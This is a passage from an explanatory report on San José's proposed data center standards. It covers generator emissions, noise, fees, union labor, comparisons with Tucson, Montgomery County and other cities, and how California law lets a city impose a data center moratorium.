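| Assumption about the catalysts | Nitrogen oxides from one large engine tested for an hour | Tests allowed in a day |
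|---|---|---|
| Not working | 44 pounds | 1 |
| Working throughout | 4.8 pounds | 11 |

These figures assume a 3.25-megawatt engine like Equinix's at full output. An operator with 36 such engines, allowed only one hour-long test a day, would need 36 days to test each engine once. The true emissions would be between the two estimates.

A cap on testing would also not cover the times when many engines run together. Microsoft's gas generators, for example, may run about nine times as long under PG&E's program for power shortages as for testing. Barring new data centers from such programs could reduce their generators' permitted running time far more than a stricter testing limit would. The standards could also require developers to model a long outage, which the state did not do for Great Oaks Boulevard.

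The noise cap would be weak if it only repeats the existing limit, which exempts generators during an outage and gives little weight to a low hum. Sound dampeners, such as mufflers, enclosures and walls, would help reduce both kinds of noise. But if the city requires dampeners without setting a noise level they must achieve, a data center could comply while neighbors still hear it at night.

In December, opponents still wanted a study of the combined health effects, according to Focal News. Caps on individual sites would not satisfy them, but a limit on total emissions in an area would come closer.

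### Reports, public notice and penalties

Regular reports on water and power would be among the most useful parts of the standards. Permit applications contain maximum loads and predictions, so the city has to guess how much power a site will draw from the grid. With reports, the city could compare a data center's real water use with the estimate in its environmental study, and check its own revenue forecasts, which depend on how busy the sites are.

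Residents would benefit only if the city published the reports. Companies often treat power use as confidential because it reveals how much business a site does. San José could reveal less about each site's business by publishing monthly figures only for water and annual totals for everything else.

The June direction also included a request for a consistent way to notify and consult the public, building on the existing outreach policy, Council Policy 6-30. A new process would be a real improvement on the limited outreach for Holger Way if it required a meeting early in the application, mailed notices to a wider area, and covered later requests to add generators.

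Any of these rules would need a credible penalty. The city can already revoke a permit when an owner violates its conditions, but closing a large data center would disrupt its customers, so officials would be reluctant to do it for a late report or a noisy fan. Fines would be easier to use, but they would have to be large enough to deter violations. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 99-megawatt site running at 70 percent would pay about $91 million a year for electricity. A fine of $1,000 a day would come to $365,000 a year, or 0.4 percent of the electricity bill. Some operators might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to fix the problem.

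Enforcement would probably be divided between the air district, which would continue to enforce its engine permits, and city staff, who would check noise, water, reports and fees. The city could require operators to pay for independent auditors, so that it did not depend on the companies' own figures or on the staff positions that PG&E funds.

### Union labor

In November, Mahan promised a union labor requirement, which usually means that contractors must sign an agreement with building trades unions. Local hiring, which the South Bay Labor Council discussed with officials, is a separate policy that favors workers who live nearby, whether or not they belong to a union.

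The city's power to require union labor depends on who owns the land. Federal law leaves most relations between private employers and unions to bargaining. In 1986 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Los Angeles could not make a taxi company's franchise depend on settling a strike. In 1993 the Court allowed a Massachusetts agency to require a union agreement for the cleanup of Boston Harbor, because the agency was paying for the work, much as a private owner would.

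San José is in its strongest position to set labor terms on the Alviso land it may lease or sell to Prologis, because it could negotiate them as the owner. A labor requirement for every data center on private land would be easier to challenge in court. The city could reduce that risk by offering developers something in return for a voluntary labor agreement, but that would weaken its claim to require union labor everywhere.

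### Fees for housing and energy

Mayor Mahan and his allies say the standards would include fees for affordable housing and for "energy reliability". Mahan said companies would pay "extra to bring down people's energy rates". He also promised no subsidies, though the city plans to help developers find sites and deal with PG&E.

San José has about 325,000 households, so an energy fee would have to raise about $19.5 million a year to cut each household's bill by $5 a month. Spread across the 1,040 megawatts of projects still without approval, that is roughly $19,000 per megawatt, or $1.9 million a year from a 99-megawatt site. Residents would notice that cut more than PG&E's promised savings, but only if most of the projects were built and the fee was charged every year. A single payment of $1.9 million would be worth about $6 per household.

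A modest fee would pay for few affordable homes. New affordable apartments in the Bay Area often cost more than $700,000 each, so $1 million could fully fund only one. The city could help fund more by combining the money with state grants and tax credits, as affordable housing developers usually do.

The fees also need a legal basis. Under the U.S. Constitution, a city that demands something in return for a building permit must show that the demand is connected to the project's effects and roughly proportionate to them. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that fees set by legislation are not exempt from this test.

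San José could find its proposed fees hard to justify. A data center employs few people, so it adds little to the demand for housing. The city has also repeated PG&E's claim that data centers lower electricity bills, which makes it harder to argue that an energy fee compensates for higher bills. The energy fee would be easier to defend if it paid for local batteries or equipment that made the grid more reliable. The city could instead use development agreements, in which a company voluntarily offers benefits in exchange for certainty about the rules it must follow. It would then have to negotiate with each developer, and the results might vary.

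### What would change for a 99-megawatt project

Prologis's proposal at 5977 Silver Creek Valley Road is a good example because it is still under review and has a maximum load of 99 megawatts. The table uses an assumed average load of 70 percent of that maximum. The costs in the table are illustrative and do not come from the city.

| Subject | Under existing rules | Under the standards |
|---|---|---|
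| Electricity | Any supplier's ordinary mix | Renewable power; if it cost half a cent more per kWh, about $3 million a year |
| Cooling | Developer's choice, subject to review | Recycled water or a low-water system; no change if Prologis chooses air cooling |
| Generators | Cleanest class of large diesel engine, limited testing | No change unless the cap is lower than existing limits |
| Noise | 55 decibels beside homes | Dampeners, and possibly a lower limit |
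| Monitoring | Depends on the permits | Sewer tests and regular reports |
| Energy fee | None | $1.9 million a year, if set to save households $5 a month as above |
| Housing fee | Not specific to data centers | A new fee of unknown size |

The power and the energy fee would together cost about $4.9 million a year, or 5 percent of the electricity bill. That would probably not stop a developer who had already found a site with power, particularly when nearby Santa Clara has so little to offer. This also suggests San José has room to ask for strict terms. The effect on neighbors could still be small, because the largest certain change in this table is to how the site buys electricity, and neighbors would be more concerned about its engines and fans.

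### Are the rules among the strictest?

KQED quoted Mahan as calling the standards "some of the highest, strictest" around. In November, he promised "the highest standards in the country in every area" that concerned the community, which is a much harder claim to support.

Speakers at the first listening session raised distance from homes, but KQED and Focal News did not list a minimum distance among San José's proposed rules. In Arizona, the City of Tucson's *Draft Redline Code Amendment Large-Scale Data Centers* would keep large data centers at least half a mile from homes and schools and 1,000 feet from commercial and office zones. Tucson's mayor and council ordered the rules in August 2025, according to the city's *Large-Scale Data Centers Proposed Code Amendment Fact Sheet* (2026), ten months before San José's committee acted.

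Tucson's draft is clearly stricter on distance than San José's proposed standards. A half-mile rule would bar data centers from about 500 acres around every home. It would exclude all three downtown sites, where people would live beside the servers. It would also have excluded Great Oaks Boulevard, where the nearest home is 640 feet away, and Holger Way, which is near a mobile home park. Such a rule might be too blunt for a dense city, and it could push more projects toward the emptier land in Alviso.

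Montgomery County, Maryland, has considered a smaller buffer, adding 500 feet to the required setbacks for data centers that adjoin schools, parks or residential zones. Even that would be impossible on San José's downtown sites. The smallest covers 1.57 acres, and a square of that area would be about 260 feet on each side.

Montgomery County's drafts are also unusually strict on electricity. According to the county, one would define zero-emission power as carbon-free electricity, or power matched hour by hour with carbon-free generation, with certificates as proof. San José's rule would be less strict on timing if it allowed matching over a whole year, but a requirement for renewable power would exclude nuclear plants, which the county's definition appears to allow.

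St. Louis instead wrote detailed conditions for one project. The City of St. Louis' *Armory Innovation Data Center Project Conditional Use Permit Provisions* (2026) required compliance in nine areas to limit the project's demands on city resources, infrastructure and neighbors. Conditions written for a single site can fit it more closely than a general rule, but San José's method treats developers alike and lets them know the terms in advance.

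Few places appear to combine rules on power, water and noise with payments for housing and household energy bills, as San José's package does, so Mahan's more modest claim is plausible. The lack of a buffer is enough to disprove his stronger claim, unless the final text includes one. The Tucson and Montgomery County rules were also drafts, so San José could still be ahead of both in what it enforces if its council acts first.

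### The December 8 vote

The planning commission endorsed the standards, and the city council was due to vote on them on the evening of Tuesday, December 8. Focal News expected the council to adopt them.

Some of the rules might not become binding immediately after a yes vote. An ordinary city ordinance needs a second vote and takes effect 30 days after that, so any changes to the zoning code would probably not apply before mid-January 2027. A policy or an urgency ordinance can take effect sooner.

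## The three-week pause and the longer moratorium residents want

The pause was due to end with the council's vote on December 8, about five weeks before any change to the zoning code could take effect. Unless the council extends the pause, the planning director could approve a data center under the old code during those weeks. The residents who marched on December 5 want a much longer halt, which state law allows only under strict conditions.

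### What the council adopted on November 17

Reporters described the pause in three ways. Menconi called it a temporary ban. Focal News wrote that the pause's sponsors wanted an "urgency ordinance", a local law that takes effect at once. According to KQED, the proposal "would effectively serve as a pledge" that the city would consider no projects until the council approved the standards.

An ordinance binds the planning director, so a developer whose application is ready for a decision would have to wait or sue. A pledge doesn't change the zoning code, so the developer could argue that the city still had to hold the hearing.

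An ordinary ordinance would have been too slow, because the usual 30-day wait would have lasted until December 17, nine days after the pause was due to end. Urgency ordinances avoid that wait, but the general rule in FindLaw's *California Code, Elections Code* requires a four-fifths vote and a statement of the facts that make them urgent.

Pamela Campos sponsored the pause with Mayor Mahan and Councilmembers David Cohen, Peter Ortiz and Domingo Candelas. It was probably a pledge rather than a ban under the state's moratorium law, because on December 7 Campos asked for a new 45-day moratorium. If the council had already used that law in November, its ban could have run until January 1, and she would probably have asked to extend it instead. Focal News is also the weaker source, since its article is unsigned and reports dozens of projects under review, several times the number on the city's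 list.

Both outlets described a halt to approvals, so city staff could presumably keep reviewing applications. Whether the pause covered Google's project on Disk Drive is less clear. The standards were also to apply to large energy-use projects, but reports of the pause mention only data centers. The pause did not affect data centers already in operation.

The pause probably delayed few decisions, if any. In July all six data centers on the city's list were still in environmental review, which the city must finish before a hearing. Three weeks that included Thanksgiving would have made little difference to applications that had been waiting for a year or more. In *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, recommends a pause of at least 180 days so that a community has time to learn about the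 issue and take part.

### How a California city can impose a longer halt

Section 65858 of the state's Government Code, which FindLaw reproduces, lets a city ban a land use temporarily while it works on new rules. The council does this by passing an interim ordinance, which has to meet these conditions:

- The use may conflict with a plan or zoning change that the city is considering, or that it intends to study within a reasonable time.
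- The council finds that the public's health, safety or welfare faces a "current and immediate threat", and that further permits would bring it about.
- Four-fifths of the council votes for it.

San José's council has 11 members, including the mayor, so the four-fifths needed for an interim ordinance is nine votes. The eight-vote figure for Campos's request is one too low if she meant to use this law. It may come from a separate city rule on emergency ordinances, but section 65858 expressly covers cities with their own charters, such as San José.

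Any three members can therefore block a moratorium. If Mahan and Cohen voted no, all nine other members would have to vote yes. The standards need only six votes.

A moratorium can last two years at most. If the council had adopted one on December 8, these would have been the latest end dates:

| Step | Length | Latest end date |
|---|---|---|
| First ban | 45 days | January 22, 2027 |
| First extension | 10 months and 15 days | December 7, 2027 |
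| Second extension | 1 year | December 7, 2028 |
| Or one longer extension instead of those two | 22 months and 15 days | December 7, 2028 |

Every extension needs a public hearing and another four-fifths vote. The council can use the single longer extension only if it gave public notice and held a hearing before adopting the first ban. State law normally requires ten days' notice, and Campos made her request the day before the meeting. A moratorium adopted that quickly would probably have needed nine votes on three occasions to last the full two years.

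Ten days before each moratorium expires, the council must issue a written report on what it has done about the problem that led to the moratorium. The council also can't let a moratorium lapse and then adopt a new one for the same reasons.

The condition about planned rules becomes harder to meet once the council adopts the standards, because the city will have finished the zoning work that could have justified a halt. A study of health effects is not itself a zoning proposal, so the council would have to identify another change it intended to study, such as a minimum distance from homes or a limit on generators in Alviso, and use the health study to help decide on it.

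### The moratorium on tobacco shops

San José recently used this procedure for tobacco shops. On November 4, 2025, the council voted unanimously to stop licensing new shops for 45 days, according to San José Spotlight's *San Jose considers temporary ban on new tobacco shops*. In December it unanimously extended the ban until November 3, 2027, as summarized in Briefly's *San Jose extends ban on new tobacco retailers until November 2027*. The extension lasts 22 months and 15 days, the longest that section 65858 allows. Existing shops can still renew their permits, but the city defers new applications while it rewrites its rules.

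Four of the five sponsors of the data center pause, Ortiz, Candelas, Campos and Cohen, were also among the councilmembers who first proposed the tobacco moratorium. They therefore knew how to impose a two-year moratorium when they proposed halting data centers for a few weeks. The tobacco moratorium took six months to go from proposal to first vote, so an "urgency" measure under this law is not always quick.

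The tobacco ban shows that the council can pass a long moratorium, but the ban's supporters had better evidence of existing harm than opponents of data centers do. City staff had counted 101 businesses that drew complaints about illegal sales, including 30 with no tobacco license. A county health assessment had found nearly seven smoke shops per square mile in Ortiz's district, twice the density elsewhere in the county. Most of the harm residents expect from data centers is still a prediction. Smoke shops are also less likely than Google or Prologis to sue the city.

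### Would data centers count as an immediate threat?

Courts have interpreted the words "current and immediate" narrowly. The California Attorney General (2023) summarized the main cases in a letter to cities and counties. The letter is about bans on housing, but it describes the same law.

In 2019 an appeals court struck down a moratorium on new charter schools in Huntington Park, near Los Angeles. To justify the moratorium, the city had relied on at least five inquiries about opening schools and several serious discussions with the schools' representatives. The court decided that "mere inquiries, requests, and meetings" were not an immediate threat. An earlier case from Redding suggests what would be enough, since an applicant there would have received a permit within 30 days if the city had not acted.

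San José's position is between those two. It has formal applications for large buildings, which are much stronger evidence than inquiries. But in August, city officials said an application filed then was unlikely to win approval before the standards were ready. A developer could quote that statement in court to show that no approval was imminent. The city would have a stronger response if one of its older applications was nearly ready for a hearing, or if it expected more quick approvals like the one at Holger Way.

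The council would also have to show what the threat was. The state reviewed Equinix's and Microsoft's sites and concluded that neither project would cause significant harm after mitigation, and a developer would certainly cite those reviews. Residents could answer that neither review settled what would happen if many sites ran their generators at once. That gap in the evidence is a good reason for a study but a weak basis for finding that the threat already exists.

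Supporters of a moratorium might do better with an argument about scale. A court upheld an urgency ordinance in Sutter County, north of Sacramento, where a proposed amendment to the general plan would have created a community of 140,000 people in a county of 65,000. The known projects in northern San José could draw about 1,150 megawatts, more than the city's entire current capacity of about 1,000. But the city would have to explain why that demand threatens the public when PG&E has agreed to build the equipment to meet it.

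The Attorney General also wrote that a city can't justify an urgency ordinance if it can address the health and safety concerns about a permit without one. San José's planning director can already refuse a data center that would harm people nearby. The Attorney General made this point about housing laws, so a court might not apply it to data centers, but it would be an obvious argument for a developer to make.

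### The downtown projects with apartments

Section 65858 has stricter rules for extending a moratorium that blocks projects in which apartments make up at least a third of the floor area. The council would need substantial evidence of a specific, measurable and unavoidable effect on health or safety, judged by existing written standards, and would have to show that no less restrictive measure would work as well. West Hollywood lost a case in 2009 because its findings about a condominium project did not identify such an effect.

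All three downtown data centers appear to fall under these rules. At 180 Park Avenue, the apartment tower would take up about 374,000 of the project's 901,000 square feet, or 41 percent. The city's list doesn't give residential floor areas for the other two sites. If their apartments were as large as those at Park Avenue, homes would fill about 57 percent of the Terraine Street project and 81 percent of the one on South First Street.

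After the first 45 days, the city could avoid the problem by exempting projects with housing, but the moratorium would then not cover the data centers that would stand closest to people's homes. Or it could keep the ban on data centers and still approve the alternative designs at Park Avenue and Terraine Street, which don't include one. The South First Street application has no alternative without a data center.

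### What other California cities have done

Several California cities went further than San José in 2026. Oakley, a small city in the eastern Bay Area, was one of the first. The Real Deal's *East Bay city hits pause on data center development* (2026) reported its decision in April. NoticeRegistry's *Ordinance — 3231 Main Street, Oakley, CA* (2026) records an urgency ordinance of May 12 that stopped the city from processing or approving applications.

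Gilroy, in southern Santa Clara County, temporarily banned new data centers after an Amazon data center was approved without public input, according to Albanese (2026) in *Gilroy council approves temporary ban on new data centers*. San Diego acted earlier in the process. Its council voted for a moratorium a week after a developer suggested building a data center on a Navy site near Old Town, according to KESQ's *San Diego City Council unanimously passes moratorium on data centers* (2026). Mayor Todd Gloria called the moratorium "a necessary and responsible step" in KPBS's report of the same title (2026).

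| City | Date in 2026 | What the council did | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakley | May 12 | Stopped processing and approving new applications while it studied health and environmental effects | Temporary |
| Gilroy | September | Banned new data centers while it revised its process | Temporary |
| San Diego | October 27 | Stopped permits, approvals and development, by a unanimous vote | 45 days, until December 11 unless extended |
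| Oakland | November | Extended an existing moratorium, by a unanimous vote | About 10 months |
| San José | November 17 | Halted approvals until its vote on the standards | Three weeks |

Oakland's moratorium is the closest to what San José's data center opponents want. *Oakland City Council Extends Data Center Moratorium for 10 Months* (Focal News, 2026) reports that Oakland staff are to study energy use and environmental effects while they draft regulations. San José wrote its standards before any such study, and residents are still asking for one.

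These votes show that a moratorium is politically possible in California, but they are weaker evidence that one would survive in court. San Diego's is probably the most vulnerable to a legal challenge, because a developer's idea is closer to the inquiries in Huntington Park than to a pending permit. Oakley and Gilroy also had less to lose than San José, which has an agreement with PG&E and has spent more than a year recruiting data centers.

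A moratorium can also lead to a permanent ban. Groton, Connecticut, stopped data centers of more than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those of more than 12,500, according to the AI Now Institute. A February agenda item shows that the city council in Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, considered asking voters to prohibit data centers citywide (City of Monterey Park, 2026).

### Which San José projects a moratorium could stop

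Only projects with a building permit and substantial work, or a development agreement, are normally safe from new rules, so a moratorium could reach most of the city's planned projects:

| Stage | Examples | Likely effect of a moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| In operation | About 20 data centers | None |
| Under construction | Microsoft in Alviso | None on work that already has permits |
| City planning permit, but possibly no building permit yet | Holger Way | Could stop it if the ban covered building permits |
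| Application filed | Silver Creek Valley Road, Orchard Parkway, Trimble Road | Would stop approval |
| Filed as a large energy-use project | Google on Disk Drive | None unless the ban covered such projects |
| No application yet | Prologis in Alviso | Would stop approval, and possibly filing |

South First Street may be an exception, because a state housing law lets developers lock in the existing rules early for projects that are mostly homes.

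The wording would matter most for Google, whose 250 megawatts are nearly a quarter of the roughly 1,040 megawatts, excluding the downtown sites, that the city has yet to approve. A ban on "data centers" alone could also encourage other companies to call their buildings research facilities.

### Time for a study, and the risk of approvals under old rules

Opponents mainly want a moratorium so that the city can study the projects' combined effects before approving more. Such a study would probably take 12 to 18 months. If it began in January 2027, it would finish between January and July 2028, after the first extension had run out but before the two-year limit. A 45-day moratorium would barely give the city time to hire a consultant, so its main use would be to keep open the option of a longer one.

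Alice Kaufman of Green Foothills made the other main argument in August, about a rush of applications. San José Spotlight quoted her as calling it a "perverse incentive". Applying early would help a developer only if the city approved the project before the standards took effect or exempted pending projects.

The city has said it will try to prevent that. Carolina Camarena, a spokesperson for the city manager, promised to "maximize the number of projects" under the new standards, which is a weaker promise than covering all of them. The council could write the standards to apply to every project that doesn't yet have a building permit, which would remove most of the need for a moratorium on these grounds.

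That would still leave the gap of about five weeks before changes to the zoning code take effect. A 45-day moratorium starting December 8 would cover the gap with about a week to spare. This may be the most practical argument for Campos's request, and it applies whether or not a cumulative study is worthwhile.

### Do the long lead times make a moratorium unnecessary?

City officials told Kaufman that permits take too long for a rush to matter, but their reply covered only applications filed in August. Most applications on the city's list are much older. If they are still pending, five of the six data centers under review in July have now waited at least the 15 months that Fortune Drive took, and Orchard Parkway has waited four years. Any of them could be close to a decision, and a project in an existing building can get one within months, as Holger Way did.

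The argument is stronger for the newest large projects. Prologis applied to build at Silver Creek Valley Road in July 2026. If its review takes 18 to 21 months, as the city and state reviews of Equinix's site did, the city would be ready to decide between January and April 2028. A one-year moratorium on approvals would end before then, so it would not delay the project. A two-year moratorium would delay it by about eight to eleven months.

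This assumes that staff would keep reviewing applications during the moratorium. If San José stopped processing them, as Oakley did, Prologis could be delayed by the full one or two years. A ban on approvals alone would protect residents just as well while delaying developers much less.

### Economic disruption and projects going elsewhere

Cohen warned that an immediate moratorium could cause major economic disruption, but the loss to the city's budget would be modest. The city estimates that delaying a 99-megawatt data center by a year would postpone $3.5 million to $6.4 million in taxes. At the same rate per megawatt, delaying Google's site by a year would postpone about $9 million to $16 million, or around 1 percent of the general fund at most. Construction workers would also wait longer for jobs, and developers would pay to hold land and equipment they couldn't use.

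A larger risk is that companies would give up on San José. The Real Deal reported that California has about 5 percent of the country's data center capacity and that its share could fall to 1 percent as other states approve projects faster. But that forecast dates from April, before most of the local bans, so it mainly reflects the state's existing disadvantages, and a moratorium in one city would add little to them.

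Demand for sites near San José is also strong. In the spring, PG&E had applications for 7.2 gigawatts of new data center demand, most of it in the San José area, according to GovTech. Many of those projects will not be built, but some companies want to be close to Silicon Valley. Nearby Santa Clara has little power to offer them. Developers that expect to wait until 2028 or later for electricity are more likely to accept a one-year moratorium than those with power available now.

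The Data Center Coalition fears that a moratorium would make the city look "closed for business," and this is the hardest argument to test. Groton's history gives companies some reason to worry that a temporary halt will become permanent. San José could reduce that worry by setting an end date and publishing a schedule for the study.

### What the city would risk in court

A developer could sue to cancel the moratorium, arguing that the council had not shown an immediate threat. If the city lost, it would have to resume approvals and might have to pay legal fees. The city is less likely to owe large compensation. In 2002 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month halt on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment, and California limits moratoriums like this one to 24 months.

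The council could change the zoning code through the ordinary process without having to find an immediate threat. It could cap the number of data centers in Alviso, require a distance from homes, or ban new data centers altogether. Such a change would need six votes instead of nine and would not expire after two years. But it would take longer to adopt and could need environmental review, and developers could still challenge it on other grounds.

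The council could delay Prologis's plans in Alviso, which account for nearly half of the power the city has yet to approve, without passing a new law. The city owns the land, so it could hold back a deal until a cumulative study is complete. This would require only a majority of the council and no finding of a threat.
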